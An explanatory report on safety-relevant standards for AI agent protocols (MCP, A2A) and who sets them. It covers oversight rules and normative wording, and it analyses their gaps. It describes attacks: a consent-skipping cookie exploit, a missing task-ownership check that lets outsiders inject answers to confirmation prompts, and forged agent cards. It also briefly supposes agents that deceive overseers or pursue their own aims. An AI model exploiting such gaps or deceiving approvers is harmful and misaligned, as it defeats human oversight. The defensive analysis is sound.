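# Who will set safety-relevant standards for interoperating AI agents

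## Agent protocols and the ways a standard gets made

Agent interoperability protocols are published message formats and rules that let AI agents and software tools from different makers work together. Current work centres on two of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group under the Linux Foundation. Agents that use these protocols can spend money, alter records and hand work to agents at other firms, so the protocols' wording affects how far a person can watch, approve or stop what an agent does.

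### Agents, tools and specifications

*Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) describes AI agents as software applications that use large language models to interact with people or other agents in order to perform tasks. A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding instructions, background documents and tools, and connecting its output to code that carries out actions.

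A tool is a function an agent can call, such as a database query or a weather lookup. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* separates tools from agents by their behaviour. A tool takes structured input and returns structured output, often in a single exchange, while an agent plans, keeps track of a long exchange and behaves less predictably. The distinction is not sharp, since a hotel chain could offer its booking system as a tool or put an agent in front of it, and the A2A Project allows for agents that expose some of their skills as tools.

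A protocol is a set of rules, a specification is the document that states them, and an implementation is the code that follows them, more or less faithfully. Code can lag behind the specification. A2A's version 1.0 froze in March 2026, but *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), dates the matching release of the JavaScript toolkit to late July. A new safety rule protects nobody until developers implement it, and they may leave it out.

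### A hotel booking across two firms

Suppose a person asks a travel company's agent for three nights in Lisbon under a price limit, and the hotel group with the right room runs its own agent. The A2A Project's *What is A2A?* also uses trip planning as its opening example.

The work begins inside the travel company, whose agent uses MCP to check the traveller's calendar and compare prices. MCP divides the job among a host, its clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model. Each client inside it connects to exactly one server, a program that offers a tool, here the calendar or the price database. The client sends a short structured message with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns a result. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and enforces consent and security policy, while each server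 receives only the context it needs. In the July 2026 version, according to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), if a tool needs the user's confirmation midway, the server requests it in its reply and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

Next the travel company's agent has to find the hotel's agent. An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed path on its owner's web domain, which lists its skills, its address and how callers must authenticate themselves. This card is enough if the travel company already knows the hotel's domain. A2A has no standard registry, so to find an unfamiliar hotel, the agent has to consult somebody's catalogue.

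Anyone can copy a card and change the address in it, so A2A lets owners sign their cards cryptographically. The signature lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, a framework started by Cisco that once competed with A2A and now complements it. The signature does not show whether the hotel group deserves the travel company's business. Ghumare treats that as a separate decision for the client's owner to make after checking the signature.

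A2A now carries the request. The hotel's agent may answer at once, or it may open a task, a unit of work with an identifier and a state. Two of the nine possible states pause the work, one because the agent needs more input (such as whether to book twin beds or a double) and the other because it needs authorisation. A person can step in during the authorisation pause. If the booking requires a non-refundable deposit, the hotel's agent can stop and explain what it wants to do, and the travel agent can agree, refuse or pass the question to the traveller. Pausing does not itself grant authorisation, and a credential that the hotel's agent obtains during one pause does not automatically cover later messages. The travel agent can also ask to cancel, although the A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not guarantee that cancellation will succeed. If the task succeeds, the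 hotel's agent returns an artifact, in this case the booking confirmation.

Rosenberg and Jennings distinguish two ways the travel agent could be authorized to deal with the hotel group. In the first, the travel company has its own relationship with the hotel group and uses a service account that is not specific to the traveller. In the second, the traveller has an account with the hotel and grants the agent a token through OAuth, a common method of giving one application limited access to another without handing over a password. The difference matters for containment because the traveller can usually revoke a token, but has nothing to revoke if the agent uses the company's account.

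Another layer handles payment. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending A2A with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), AP2 supplies the payment authorisation while the shopping and merchant agents communicate over A2A. The hotel's agent has probably also been using MCP to call its own tools, such as the room inventory, and none of those calls are visible to the travel agent.

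### What a protocol can and cannot govern

Neither firm in the example can inspect the other's software. They have agreed only on the messages between them, so the protocol is an obvious place to put a safety rule. A common protocol also reduces duplicated work. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu et al., 2026) presents MCP as a response to the N × M integration problem, in which N agents and M tools need a separate adapter for every pair. For 50 agents and 200 tools, that is 10,000 adapters, compared with 250 implementations if every party supports the same protocol once. A rule on logging or approval in the protocol would likewise need only those 250 implementations, whereas bilateral contracts would have to repeat it for every pair.

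Protocols also create checkpoints outside the model. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web must carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a company's gateway can authorise a call without parsing the message body. The gateway can then enforce a rule such as "no agent in this department may use the payments tool" regardless of the model's reasoning.

The protocols do not govern how a model thinks. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture Overview* disclaims any role in how applications use language models or manage the context they receive. A2A's designers made opacity a principle, so agents can cooperate without needing to share "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". A hotel agent whose model has misread the price limit, or has absorbed an instruction planted in a web page, can still send well-formed messages. Xiong and colleagues similarly note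 that a description of how to call a tool does not guarantee that a given call is authorised or safe in context. They add that opacity, which firms like because it protects their internal designs, makes it harder to verify what an agent did and to assign liability.

Agent protocols can enforce some of their rules but not others. A2A 1.0 forbids an agent from sending a bare message on a stream where it has already opened a task. The version 0.3 server software allowed this, but the 1.0 software raises an error. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification tells hosts to obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool, but a server cannot check whether the user was shown a consent prompt. The specification states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

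A protocol could narrow that gap by requiring evidence, such as a signed approval that the receiving agent checks before it acts. The evidence would still look the same whether or not the traveller had read the question. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an opinion piece by one of its participants, raises this worry, which it calls prompt fatigue, and asks whether standardisation might make it worse.

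### Four routes to a common standard

Publishing a protocol openly does not make it a standard, as Mazin Gilbert, executive director of the Agentic AI Foundation, pointed out in Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). A protocol can become a standard in four ways, which differ in who may take part, how they decide and what gives the result force.

In market adoption, a firm releases a protocol and changes it as it sees fit, and other firms adopt it or ignore it, with no formal membership or meetings. The pressure to adopt comes from the network effect, which is the gain each user of a standard gets when others adopt the same one. For example, a hotel group whose customers' agents all use A2A loses bookings if it insists on another protocol.

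A consortium is a standards group whose members are mostly firms that pay to join. Its boards and committees make the decisions, and members that pay higher fees often have more influence. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reported that each of the Agentic AI Foundation's eight top-tier members had one seat on the technical committee. Consortia can also include non-commercial members. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists government organisations among the recruits. A consortium's standards get their force from members' willingness to build them into their products, and from any conformance tests or trademarks the group controls.

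An open standards body writes internet standards by consensus through a public process and does not rely on state recognition for its authority. Nobody has to use the standards. Implementers adopt them because they work, because others use them, and because objectors were heard during the process.

Formal bodies are standards organisations that states recognise or that consist of national members. Countries hold the votes rather than firms, though company engineers do much of the drafting. Their standards are also usually voluntary when published. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes standards as soft law, alongside codes of conduct and principles, and reserves "hard law" for legislation and regulation. Formal bodies differ from other standard-setters in how readily governments cite their work in laws, purchasing rules and trade agreements.

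| Body | Route | Who takes part | How it decides | What gives the result force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | Consortium | Firms in paid tiers, plus associate members | Board on money, members and new projects; each project's maintainers on technical content | Use in members' products |
| IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force) | Open standards body | Any individual; no formal membership | Rough consensus, which chairs judge without a formal count | Voluntary use; citation in other standards |
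| W3C (World Wide Web Consortium) | Open standards body | Organisations that pay dues; the public may comment | Consensus in working groups, then review by members | Voluntary use, above all by browser makers |
| ISO/IEC | Formal body | National standards bodies | Ballots of national members | Voluntary until a law or contract cites it |
| ITU (International Telecommunication Union) | Formal body | States; companies as sector members | Mostly consensus; states approve texts with regulatory implications | Voluntary until national law adopts it |
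| CEN-CENELEC | Formal body | National members from European countries | Weighted national votes | National adoption; legal effect in the EU as a harmonised standard |

The W3C fits its row least well, since it has "consortium" in its name and charges its members. It belongs with the open bodies because it publishes its drafts for anyone to criticise and members who pay higher fees don't get more votes. Besides these six, Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names the IEEE, OASIS and the OpenID Foundation among the organisations working on parts of AI standards, and finds less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

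### Two hard cases

MCP combines more than one route. In December 2025, Anthropic gave it to a new consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation. Under the terms that the Model Context Protocol (2025) project announced, the foundation's board took charge of budgets, recruitment and the approval of new projects, while MCP kept full autonomy over its technical direction and its existing maintainers went on making the decisions. Anthropic also promised that the governance model would not change.

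A standard like MCP is easier to classify by who makes each decision about it than as a single document. Buyers and developers decided through the market that MCP would be widely used. A consortium decides where the protocol is housed and who pays for that. A small group of maintainers decides whether a given sentence about user consent is a requirement or a recommendation, and that decision matters most for safety.

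Donating a protocol still has consequences. Google said it donated A2A to the Linux Foundation to keep the protocol independent of any vendor. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that direct competitors will keep working together only under governance that none of them controls, though it has an interest in saying so. Events are at least consistent with this argument. Google donated A2A in June 2025, and IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into it that August.

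The IETF is the opposite case. No treaty or statute backs it, it cannot fine anyone, and its standards are formally as optional as a start-up's. Engineers nevertheless treat them as settled, and the agent protocols are evidence of this. Both MCP and A2A define MUST and SHOULD by reference to RFC 2119, a document in the numbered series in which the IETF publishes. MCP's July 2026 release takes a check on login servers from RFC 9207, and A2A's card signatures follow RFC 7515. Projects with no obligation to the IETF have made parts of its work binding on their own implementers, and each new citation makes it harder for the next project to do things differently.

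Only finished IETF standards carry that authority, since anyone may post a draft. The framework by Rosenberg and Jennings was a draft, and it expired in April 2026 after the usual six months. A document can also benefit from the IETF's reputation without having gone through its consensus process. For example, A2A's signing rules also rely on RFC 8785, which was published in the same series as an independent submission and never went through IETF consensus. Unlike plain market adoption, the IETF process is open to people with no product to sell, including those who want a safety rule that no vendor has requested.

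Who decides on a protocol and how binding its safety content is are therefore separate questions. A formal body can publish a standard that consists entirely of recommendations, and a single firm can make a check unavoidable by refusing connections from software that lacks it. In the June 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, half a year after the donation, "MUST" was binding only when written in capital letters. The sentence on obtaining consent before a tool runs used a lowercase "must", so it did not have that binding sense.

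## Oversight and containment requirements, and what makes one mandatory

An oversight requirement is a rule that lets a responsible person see, approve, stop or later reconstruct what an agent does. A containment requirement limits what an agent can reach or pass on. MCP and A2A contain both kinds, but the wording can be weak. MCP's sentence on consent, for example, uses a lowercase "must". Wording alone does not determine whether a requirement is mandatory in practice, because a developer can ignore a capitalised MUST for years if nobody tests for it, and a large customer can insist on something the specification leaves optional.

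### Five functions

Agent identity and attribution let each party know which agent acted and on whose behalf. If the traveller in the Lisbon example disputes a charge, the hotel group needs to show that the request came from the travel company's agent and that the agent was acting for this traveller. The A2A Project requires servers to authenticate every incoming request against whatever requirements they declare in their agent cards. Under MCP's lighter rule, listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, clients SHOULD identify themselves on each request, in a field they fill in themselves.

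Limited and revocable permission gives an agent only the access its job needs and lets someone take it back. The traveller's token might cover a single booking under the price limit and expire the same evening. MCP launched without an authorization framework. According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, the project added its first in March 2025, and it is still optional. MCP's Roots feature gave a server a list of folders to work in, but IntuitionLabs describes it as advisory context, not access control. The maintainers deprecated Roots in July 2026.

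Human confirmation and interruption means a person can approve an action before it happens, or halt it. In AGNTCY's example, an agent stops mid-task to ask before restarting a payments service in production. The example in Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of that year's revision, is a server that asks whether to delete three files.

Logging and tracing let investigators work out what happened. If the hotel charges the traveller twice, an investigator has to find out which agent sent the second request and why. The July 2026 revision of MCP standardises the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, so one trace can follow a tool call from the host through the client to the server and on to whatever the server calls. Requests are harder to trace across protocols. According to Ghumare, builders complain that a request may pass to another firm's agent over A2A and then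 reach MCP servers through a gateway, with separate instrumentation at each layer.

Isolating failures keeps one bad component from damaging the rest. An MCP server that needs a third-party service must get its own authorization from the user and may not reuse the credentials the client sent, so a leak at the server does not expose everything the client can reach. In A2A, credentials sometimes pass through a chain of agents, and every agent in the chain can read them. The A2A Project therefore recommends tying each credential to the agent that requested it, so no other agent in the chain can use it.

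Confirmation and logging are forms of oversight, while permission and isolation are forms of containment. Identity serves both, because nobody can question an agent or revoke its access without knowing which agent it is.

### Security and alignment

Ordinary security keeps out parties who have no right to be there. A2A, for instance, requires encryption in production, which stops an eavesdropper from reading the booking. But encryption doesn't stop a hotel agent that is authorized to charge the traveller's card from charging it for thirty nights instead of three. A rough way to distinguish security from oversight and containment is to ask whether a measure would still be useful if there were no attackers. Encryption would be of little use, but a spending limit or a confirmation prompt would still catch the hotel agent's mistake. Identity and permission requirements fall into both categories,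 because they keep strangers out and also limit what a legitimate agent can do.

The separation is useful for sorting rules, but in practice the failures overlap. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security and safety in MCP, describes how a model that hallucinates a tool's parameters can send sensitive data to a public log, causing a breach without an attacker. According to the survey, a conventional firewall cannot detect the intent behind an MCP message, and a filter on the model's text cannot detect the effects of a tool call.

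Model alignment concerns what the model is trying to do, and developers work on it through training and testing before the agent sends any message. The five functions do not depend on that work having succeeded. A token limited to one booking restricts the agent in the same way whether the model misread the request, followed an instruction planted in a web page or pursued some aim of its own.

Confirmation depends more on the model than a spending limit does. An A2A agent that asks its client for authorization has to explain what it needs, and the person deciding may rely on that explanation. If the model is mistaken or deceptive, the explanation may be too. MCP partly addresses this by recommending that clients show the user the tool's actual inputs before calling it, so that a user approving a payment, for example, sees the amount and account number as well as a summary.

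### Scoring protocols for governance

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, tried to measure how much of this kind of control the protocols contain. They graded five specifications, as they stood in June 2026, on six dimensions: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, human escalation, and audit. A specification earned two points on a dimension if it fully defined what was needed, one if it covered a subset, and none if it had nothing relevant, for a maximum of 12.

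| Protocol | Purpose | Score out of 12 | Source of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | 1 | Audit: connection state and structured results |
| A2A | Delegation between agents | 1 | Membership: agent cards that directories can list |
| ACP (Agent Communication Protocol) | Structured messages | 2 | Membership: roles in a conversation. Deliberation: messages to propose, accept, reject and counter |
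| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | Routing between agents | 0 | None |
| ERC-8004 | Trust registries on the Ethereum blockchain | 2 | Membership: an identity registry. Audit: tamper-evident transactions |

No protocol received full marks on any criterion, and 24 of the 30 grades were "absent", including all five for human escalation. Kang and Diponegoro conclude that governance is a missing layer above the current protocols rather than a feature that each happens to lack.

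The low scores are largely due to the choice of dimensions, which Kang and Diponegoro devised themselves from Habermas's theory of deliberation, parliamentary procedure, research on multi-agent systems, and regulatory texts such as the EU AI Act. They have in mind agents that make decisions as a group. In their worked example, five agents judge whether a software design complies with policy. The agents cast sealed votes, a minority opinion is recorded, and the case goes to a vice-president if average confidence falls below 0.6. An organisation might well want this, but the Lisbon booking needs no vote, and it is hard to see why it would be less safe without voting or recorded dissent. The six dimensions do not include revocable permission or isolation, so a protocol that let owners cut off a rogue agent within a second would score no higher for it.

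Human escalation and audit are the two dimensions closest to oversight. Kang and Diponegoro define escalation as conditions and mechanisms for sending decisions to a human authority. They mark it as absent from A2A, reasoning that a client can at most delegate a task to an agent with a person behind it. They do not discuss the two task states in which an A2A agent pauses for more input or for authorization. The A2A Project's specification lists human approval before a destructive action as a use of the authorization state. This wording is fairly new, as version 0.2.1, published by A2A Protocol, described in-task authentication as a way to get extra credentials for another system.

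A2A therefore has a mechanism for escalation but no conditions that trigger it, which fits Kang and Diponegoro's definition of partial coverage, worth one point. Full credit would be too generous, because the paused task goes to the client, which may refer it to another agent or a software service instead of a person. MCP could also earn one point for its elicitation feature, which lets a server ask the user a question. Kang and Diponegoro considered this and decided against it, because asking a user for input is different from escalating a group's decision. Their reasoning fits their interest in communities of agents, but it is less persuasive if the question is whether a person can step in. With both changes, MCP and A2A would each score 2 out of 12.

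Two other details of the assessment are out of date. ACP had already merged into A2A, so the five protocols were not all live alternatives. MCP received its single point partly because of its sessions, which the July 2026 revision removed a month after the assessment.

The finding about extensions is better supported than the scores. A2A lets anyone define additions to the protocol, including new kinds of data and new task states, so a group that wanted an escalation rule could have written one without permission. Kang and Diponegoro found four official example extensions, none about governance, and no proposals for a governance extension. They still expected the gap to narrow within six to twelve months.

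### Five levels of force

A requirement can bind developers in several ways. The mildest is the normative keyword, a capitalised word such as MUST, SHOULD or MAY that states how strongly a specification demands something. RFC 2119, which Scott Bradner wrote for the IETF in 1997, gives the usual definitions. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MAY leaves the choice open. SHOULD lets a developer do otherwise for a good reason, after weighing the consequences, but the developer doesn't have to record that reason or show it to anyone.

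| Level | Who applies it | What a product risks if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Normative keyword | The developer who reads the specification | It cannot honestly claim to conform |
| Conformance test | Anyone who runs the test | A visible failure |
| Certification or listing | Whoever controls the badge or directory | Losing the badge or the place in the directory |
| Contract or procurement | The buyer | Losing the sale, or a claim for breach |
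| Law | Regulators and courts | Fines, a ban or liability |

Requirements don't have to pass through these levels in order. A bank can write into a contract that every agent must keep approval records for seven years, whatever the protocol recommends. The Agentic AI Foundation expects many enterprises to connect MCP authorization to the identity systems they already run, and company policy can then be stricter than the specification. A statute can also impose a duty that no standard includes.

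MCP's use of tests has grown. The project changes its specification through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). Under rules introduced with the 2026 revision, a standards-track SEP cannot reach final status until someone adds a matching scenario to the conformance suite. The project also uses the suite to sort its official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers build on, into tiers. IntuitionLabs cites an official figure of nearly half a billion monthly downloads for the top tier. A rule built into those kits can reach many products whose developers never read the specification.

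The tiers are the closest thing to certification in MCP's own process, but they grade only the kits. The consent screen is part of the host application built on a kit, so a host can use a top-tier kit and have no consent screen. A2A has comparable tools. Ghumare describes an inspector that checks an agent's messages and a testing kit that the project runs against its own code. He considers the testing kit the closest thing A2A has to a conformance suite.

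Individual firms can also impose requirements. An A2A agent can mark an extension as required on its agent card, and must then return an error to any client that does not support it. A hotel group could use this to demand signed approval for every deposit. The extension would remain optional under A2A, but anyone who wanted a room from that group would have to use it. As a safeguard against misuse, an extension must not provide a way around the agent's main security controls.

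### The wording in MCP

Since 2024, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools has stated that "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. The same wording appears in *Tools*, the page for the July 2026 version, and in the draft for the next version. Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one and ask the user to confirm operations.

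The sentence immediately follows a statement that tools are designed to be "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them on its own. The two are compatible only because the human check is a recommendation. If it were a MUST, every unattended agent would violate the standard, even one that only files invoices overnight.

The same page sets stricter rules for servers, which MUST validate tool inputs, apply proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. It only recommends measures for clients, which are closer to the user. They SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the tool inputs and keep an audit log.

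MCP does use MUST for some consent rules, including those for elicitation. In the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol), applications SHOULD show which server is asking, let users review their answers and offer clear ways to decline or cancel. By November 2025, clients MUST do all this (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The change shows that the maintainers can tighten an oversight rule within a few months, with no outside body involved.

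Model Context Protocol (2025) describes an attack on proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to third-party services. When a user first approves the connection, the browser stores a cookie recording that consent. An attacker then sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the third party's login server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for access. Proxy servers therefore MUST obtain consent separately for each client.

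These cases suggest that MCP requires consent for ordinary security, where an outsider could exploit its absence (for instance, by tricking a user into typing a password into the wrong form), but only recommends it for human oversight, where the danger is that the user's own agent does something foolish. The mechanism is much the same in both cases, a question on a screen.

Even the stronger wording imposes duties only on clients that support elicitation, an optional feature, and only when a server requests input. A server that deletes the three files without asking breaks none of these duties. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) is also inconsistent. It says in a warning near the top that clients MUST provide clear options to decline and cancel, but in a list further down that they SHOULD allow users to decline at any time.

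The July 2026 revision turned some recommendations into requirements and moved other requirements out of the core. Servers may now ask the user a question only while they are handling a request from that user's client. Earlier versions recommended this, and the revision's announcement describes it as required. Servers have hardly any way to break the rule, since their questions now travel inside their replies to calls. Users benefit because every prompt relates to something they or their agent started. The rule does not require a server to ask before doing something drastic.

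By contrast, the maintainers deprecated the protocol's own logging feature and pointed developers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open framework for recording what software does, or to plain error output. The old feature will keep working for at least a year. The change won't necessarily lead to fewer records, and the new trace fields may make good records easier to link. But each operator now has more control over whether to keep records and in what form.

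The revision also moved long-running tasks out of the core into an extension, and new features can now start as extensions and may remain so. Both sides have to opt in to an extension. A good approval feature for MCP would therefore probably start as an extension, which a product could omit and still conform. Akamai, which sells security services, is critical of the revision as a whole. In an analysis reported by SecurityWeek, it concludes that security decisions the protocol used to enforce are increasingly left to server developers and platform operators.

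A2A's approval requirements are also conditional. An agent that passes an authorization request to its client MUST track the work as a task and move the task into the authorization state, and normally MUST explain what it needs. But the agent decides whether to ask, and an agent that never asks still conforms. The main duties in the two protocols compare as follows.

| Function | MCP, July 2026 | A2A 1.0 | What the other party can check |
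|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and attribution | Clients SHOULD identify themselves | Servers MUST authenticate requests; owners MAY sign agent cards | A signature or token, but not a self-reported name |
| Limited and revocable permission | Servers MUST apply proper access controls; the authorization framework is optional | Servers MUST refuse clients that lack permission; each operator sets the policy | Some of it, by attempting a forbidden request |
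| Confirmation and interruption | A human SHOULD be able to deny tool calls | An agent that asks its client for authorization MUST pause the task | That an answer came back, but not who gave it |
| Logging and tracing | Clients SHOULD log tool use | Tracing is an optional extension | Trace identifiers, but not whether anyone keeps the records |
| Isolation of failures | Servers MUST NOT reuse a client's credentials for other services | Credentials passed along a chain SHOULD work only for the agent that asked | Very little from outside |

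### What the other party can check

The last column of the table depends on what information the two firms exchange. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide to A2A, a caller gets an agent card, a task identifier and the states the task passes through. A duty is easy to enforce if complying with it leaves evidence in one of these, because the other party can refuse to continue if that evidence is missing.

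A signed agent card is the clearest example. The owner first puts the card into a standard form, c, so that spacing and field order make no difference. The owner then computes a signature s = Sign(private key, c) and publishes s with the card. A client that receives the card rebuilds the standard form as c′ and runs Verify(public key, c′, s). The check succeeds only if c′ equals c and the two keys are a matching pair, so it fails if somebody has altered even one character of the hotel agent's address. The client does not have to trust the owner's account of how it handles its cards.

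To verify a signature, the client needs the right public key. A signature can include a web address for the key, so a forger could alter a card, sign it with their own key and supply that key's address. It is safer to take keys from a store the client already trusts, which the A2A specification permits. But the specification only recommends verification and makes signing optional, so both sides may skip the best-understood check in either protocol.

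Human review leaves no comparable evidence for the server to check. When an MCP server requests input from a user, the client returns "accept", "decline" or "cancel". The protocol defines "accept" as explicit approval by the user, but the server receives the same response if the client accepts automatically without consulting the user. Changing the requirement from SHOULD to MUST would not help, because the server could not detect a violation of either.

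One of MCP's two elicitation modes, URL mode, gives the server somewhat better evidence of who responded. The server sends the user to a web page, usually to enter a password or make a payment, and the exchange bypasses the client. The server can then confirm, without relying on the client, that whoever opened the page is logged in to the account that started the request. It still cannot confirm that the user pressed the button, because another person or a program with control of the browser session could have done so. In A2A, an agent can also contact a human directly instead of going through its client, and credentials normally reach the agent through a separate secure channel.

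Signed statements can make an oversight requirement checkable, but not the quality of the review. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), an internet draft due to expire in August 2026, proposes access tokens with signed entries for the agent's identity, the chain of delegation and any human oversight requirements. A receiving agent could then verify that a purchase needs approval and that nobody along the chain had deleted the condition. Payment mandates similarly use signatures to record what a buyer authorised. The AAP draft notes that human approval may not be available when an agent acts.

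Access control falls somewhere between signatures and human review, because an outsider can test it by trying something forbidden. Such a rule can be dropped before publication, as happened with MCP's Tasks extension, which lets a server start a long job and give the client an identifier for collecting the result. One of the proposals behind the extension said that servers MUST check, on every request, that the client has permission to access the task. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026) reports that the published extension omits that sentence. The extension reproduced the proposal's other three security points word for word.

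Without the check, anyone who obtains a task's identifier can read its result, cancel it or inject a response. Since a task can pause to ask for input, the injected response might answer a confirmation question. A gap in ordinary security would then defeat human oversight as well. Mindgard told the maintainers about the problem on 30 July 2026, two days after the release, according to its accompanying notice, *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026).

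Someone on the project had looked at the rule, because the conformance suite lists it but excludes it from testing as "not observable at the protocol level" without a particular login scheme. Mindgard does not think this explains the omission, because the suite excluded a rule on unguessable identifiers for much the same reason and that rule was not omitted. It suspects a copying error. Mindgard sells security testing and has an interest in finding such gaps, but it provides the commands anyone needs to repeat the comparison.

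MCP's core text tells servers to ensure that no data goes to unauthorised parties, and a defender of the extension could cite this. Mindgard reads the passage as covering whether a token was issued for the right server, not who owns which task, though the wording is arguably broad enough to cover both. However, the project's six-step guide to building a Tasks server doesn't mention task ownership, and a server built by following it would pass the tests. Mindgard advises checking ownership on every request anyway, and suggests that buyers turn its recommendations into questions for vendors.

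The exclusion also limits MCP's new link between proposals and tests, because the suite can cover duties that appear in messages, such as a required header, but not those carried out inside a company. Requirements for identity checks and message formats will therefore tend to become more binding as the suite grows. Those for human review, record-keeping and much of isolation will be backed only by keywords in the specification unless somebody obtains the right to inspect a company's internal practices, which usually takes an auditor, a contract or a statute.

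### Servers in use

Two scans cited in a Forkast article about the move to a stateless protocol show how far deployed MCP servers can fall short of the specification. The security company Trend Micro found 492 servers reachable over the network with neither authentication nor encryption, which together exposed 1,402 tools. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 servers and judged 36.7% of them potentially vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly, such as a company's internal network.

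The Trend Micro figure is a count, so it does not show what share of servers lack authentication. Some of the 492 servers may comply with the specification, because MCP's authorization framework is optional and an owner may want a weather tool to be open to all. But servers MUST apply "proper access controls", and some owners of the 1,402 tools probably did not mean strangers to use them. The specification does not define "proper", so whether a given server complies is open to argument.

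BlueRock's result concerns a firmer rule, that servers MUST validate all tool inputs. Request forgery typically works because a server fetches whatever address it receives. If even half of the potential vulnerabilities are real, nearly a fifth of the servers scanned break this rule. The scan did not measure other aspects of permissions, such as whether tokens were too broad or whether owners could revoke them.

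Both studies looked at servers, which a researcher can probe from outside. Neither measured how often clients ask a person before they call a tool, or how often that person refuses. The companies that make the host applications hold those records.

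## Convergence through the market

Anthropic and Google each published a protocol and left other firms to use or ignore it. Since the 1980s, economists have studied standards that spread this way. Their models explain why one protocol can end up with nearly the whole market, and why it may not be the one with the best controls on what agents do. They still disagree about how often an inferior standard wins.

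### Network effects and tipping

A telephone is worth more to its owner when more people have telephones. A personal computer also gains value when others buy similar machines, but indirectly, because developers then write more software for it. Katz and Shapiro (1985) model both effects in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. A2A resembles the telephone, since a travel company's agent is more useful when it can reach more hotel agents. MCP is closer to the computer, because developers write more MCP servers when more applications can use them.

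In the model, a customer's gain from buying a product is

r + v(y) − p

where r is what the product would be worth to that customer if nobody else used it, y is the number of users the customer expects it to have, v(y) is the value of a network that size, and p is the price. Customers buy whichever product gives them the largest gain. If two incompatible products cost the same, as free protocols do, everyone chooses the one with the larger expected network.

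Customers choose before they know how large each network will become. Katz and Shapiro therefore look for outcomes in which customers' expectations prove correct, and they find that the same costs and tastes can support several such outcomes. If customers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it does dominate. Under other expectations, several firms share the market. A market tips when one standard's lead becomes self-reinforcing and its rivals fade. Tipping isn't inevitable in this model, because the value customers get from network size, v(y), rises more and more slowly as a network grows. An agent that can already reach 50,000 tools may gain little from another 10,000.

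Firms can also make their networks compatible. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose this because they would lose an advantage, while small firms tend to favour it. Any firm involved can veto a joint standard, but a single firm can build an adapter without the others' agreement. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines.

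Users may stay with an old standard even when all of them would prefer a new one, which economists call excess inertia. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 how this can happen when firms are unsure of one another's preferences. Each would switch if the others did, but none wants to risk switching alone. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they considered users who arrive over time and found that the earliest to switch bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility. They found that the opposite problem, excess momentum, can also occur, in which newcomers rush to a new standard and strand the people still using the old one.

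### Path dependence and the QWERTY dispute

An outcome is path-dependent if early events, including accidents, have a lasting influence on it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Competing designs had no typebars to jam, and some used a more sensible keyboard, but QWERTY had become the standard by the mid-1890s.

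David attributes this to three conditions. Typists' training and their employers' keyboards had to match. Each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine more useful to employers, and each new machine made the training more useful to typists. Retraining a typist was expensive, but changing a machine was increasingly cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Agent protocols clearly meet the first two conditions, since an application and a server need a common protocol and each new user benefits the others. The third applies less strongly, because a developer can rewrite a connector more easily than a typist can learn a new keyboard layout.

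*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars have just arrived and people may drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everybody joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, the winner need not be the better one, and small incentives won't persuade individual drivers to switch. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that lock-in can become more likely when people correctly anticipate what later adopters will do. Arthur's basic model assumes that nobody owns or promotes the competing technologies. MCP and A2A both had wealthy sponsors, so chance probably played a smaller part in their success than it does in the model.

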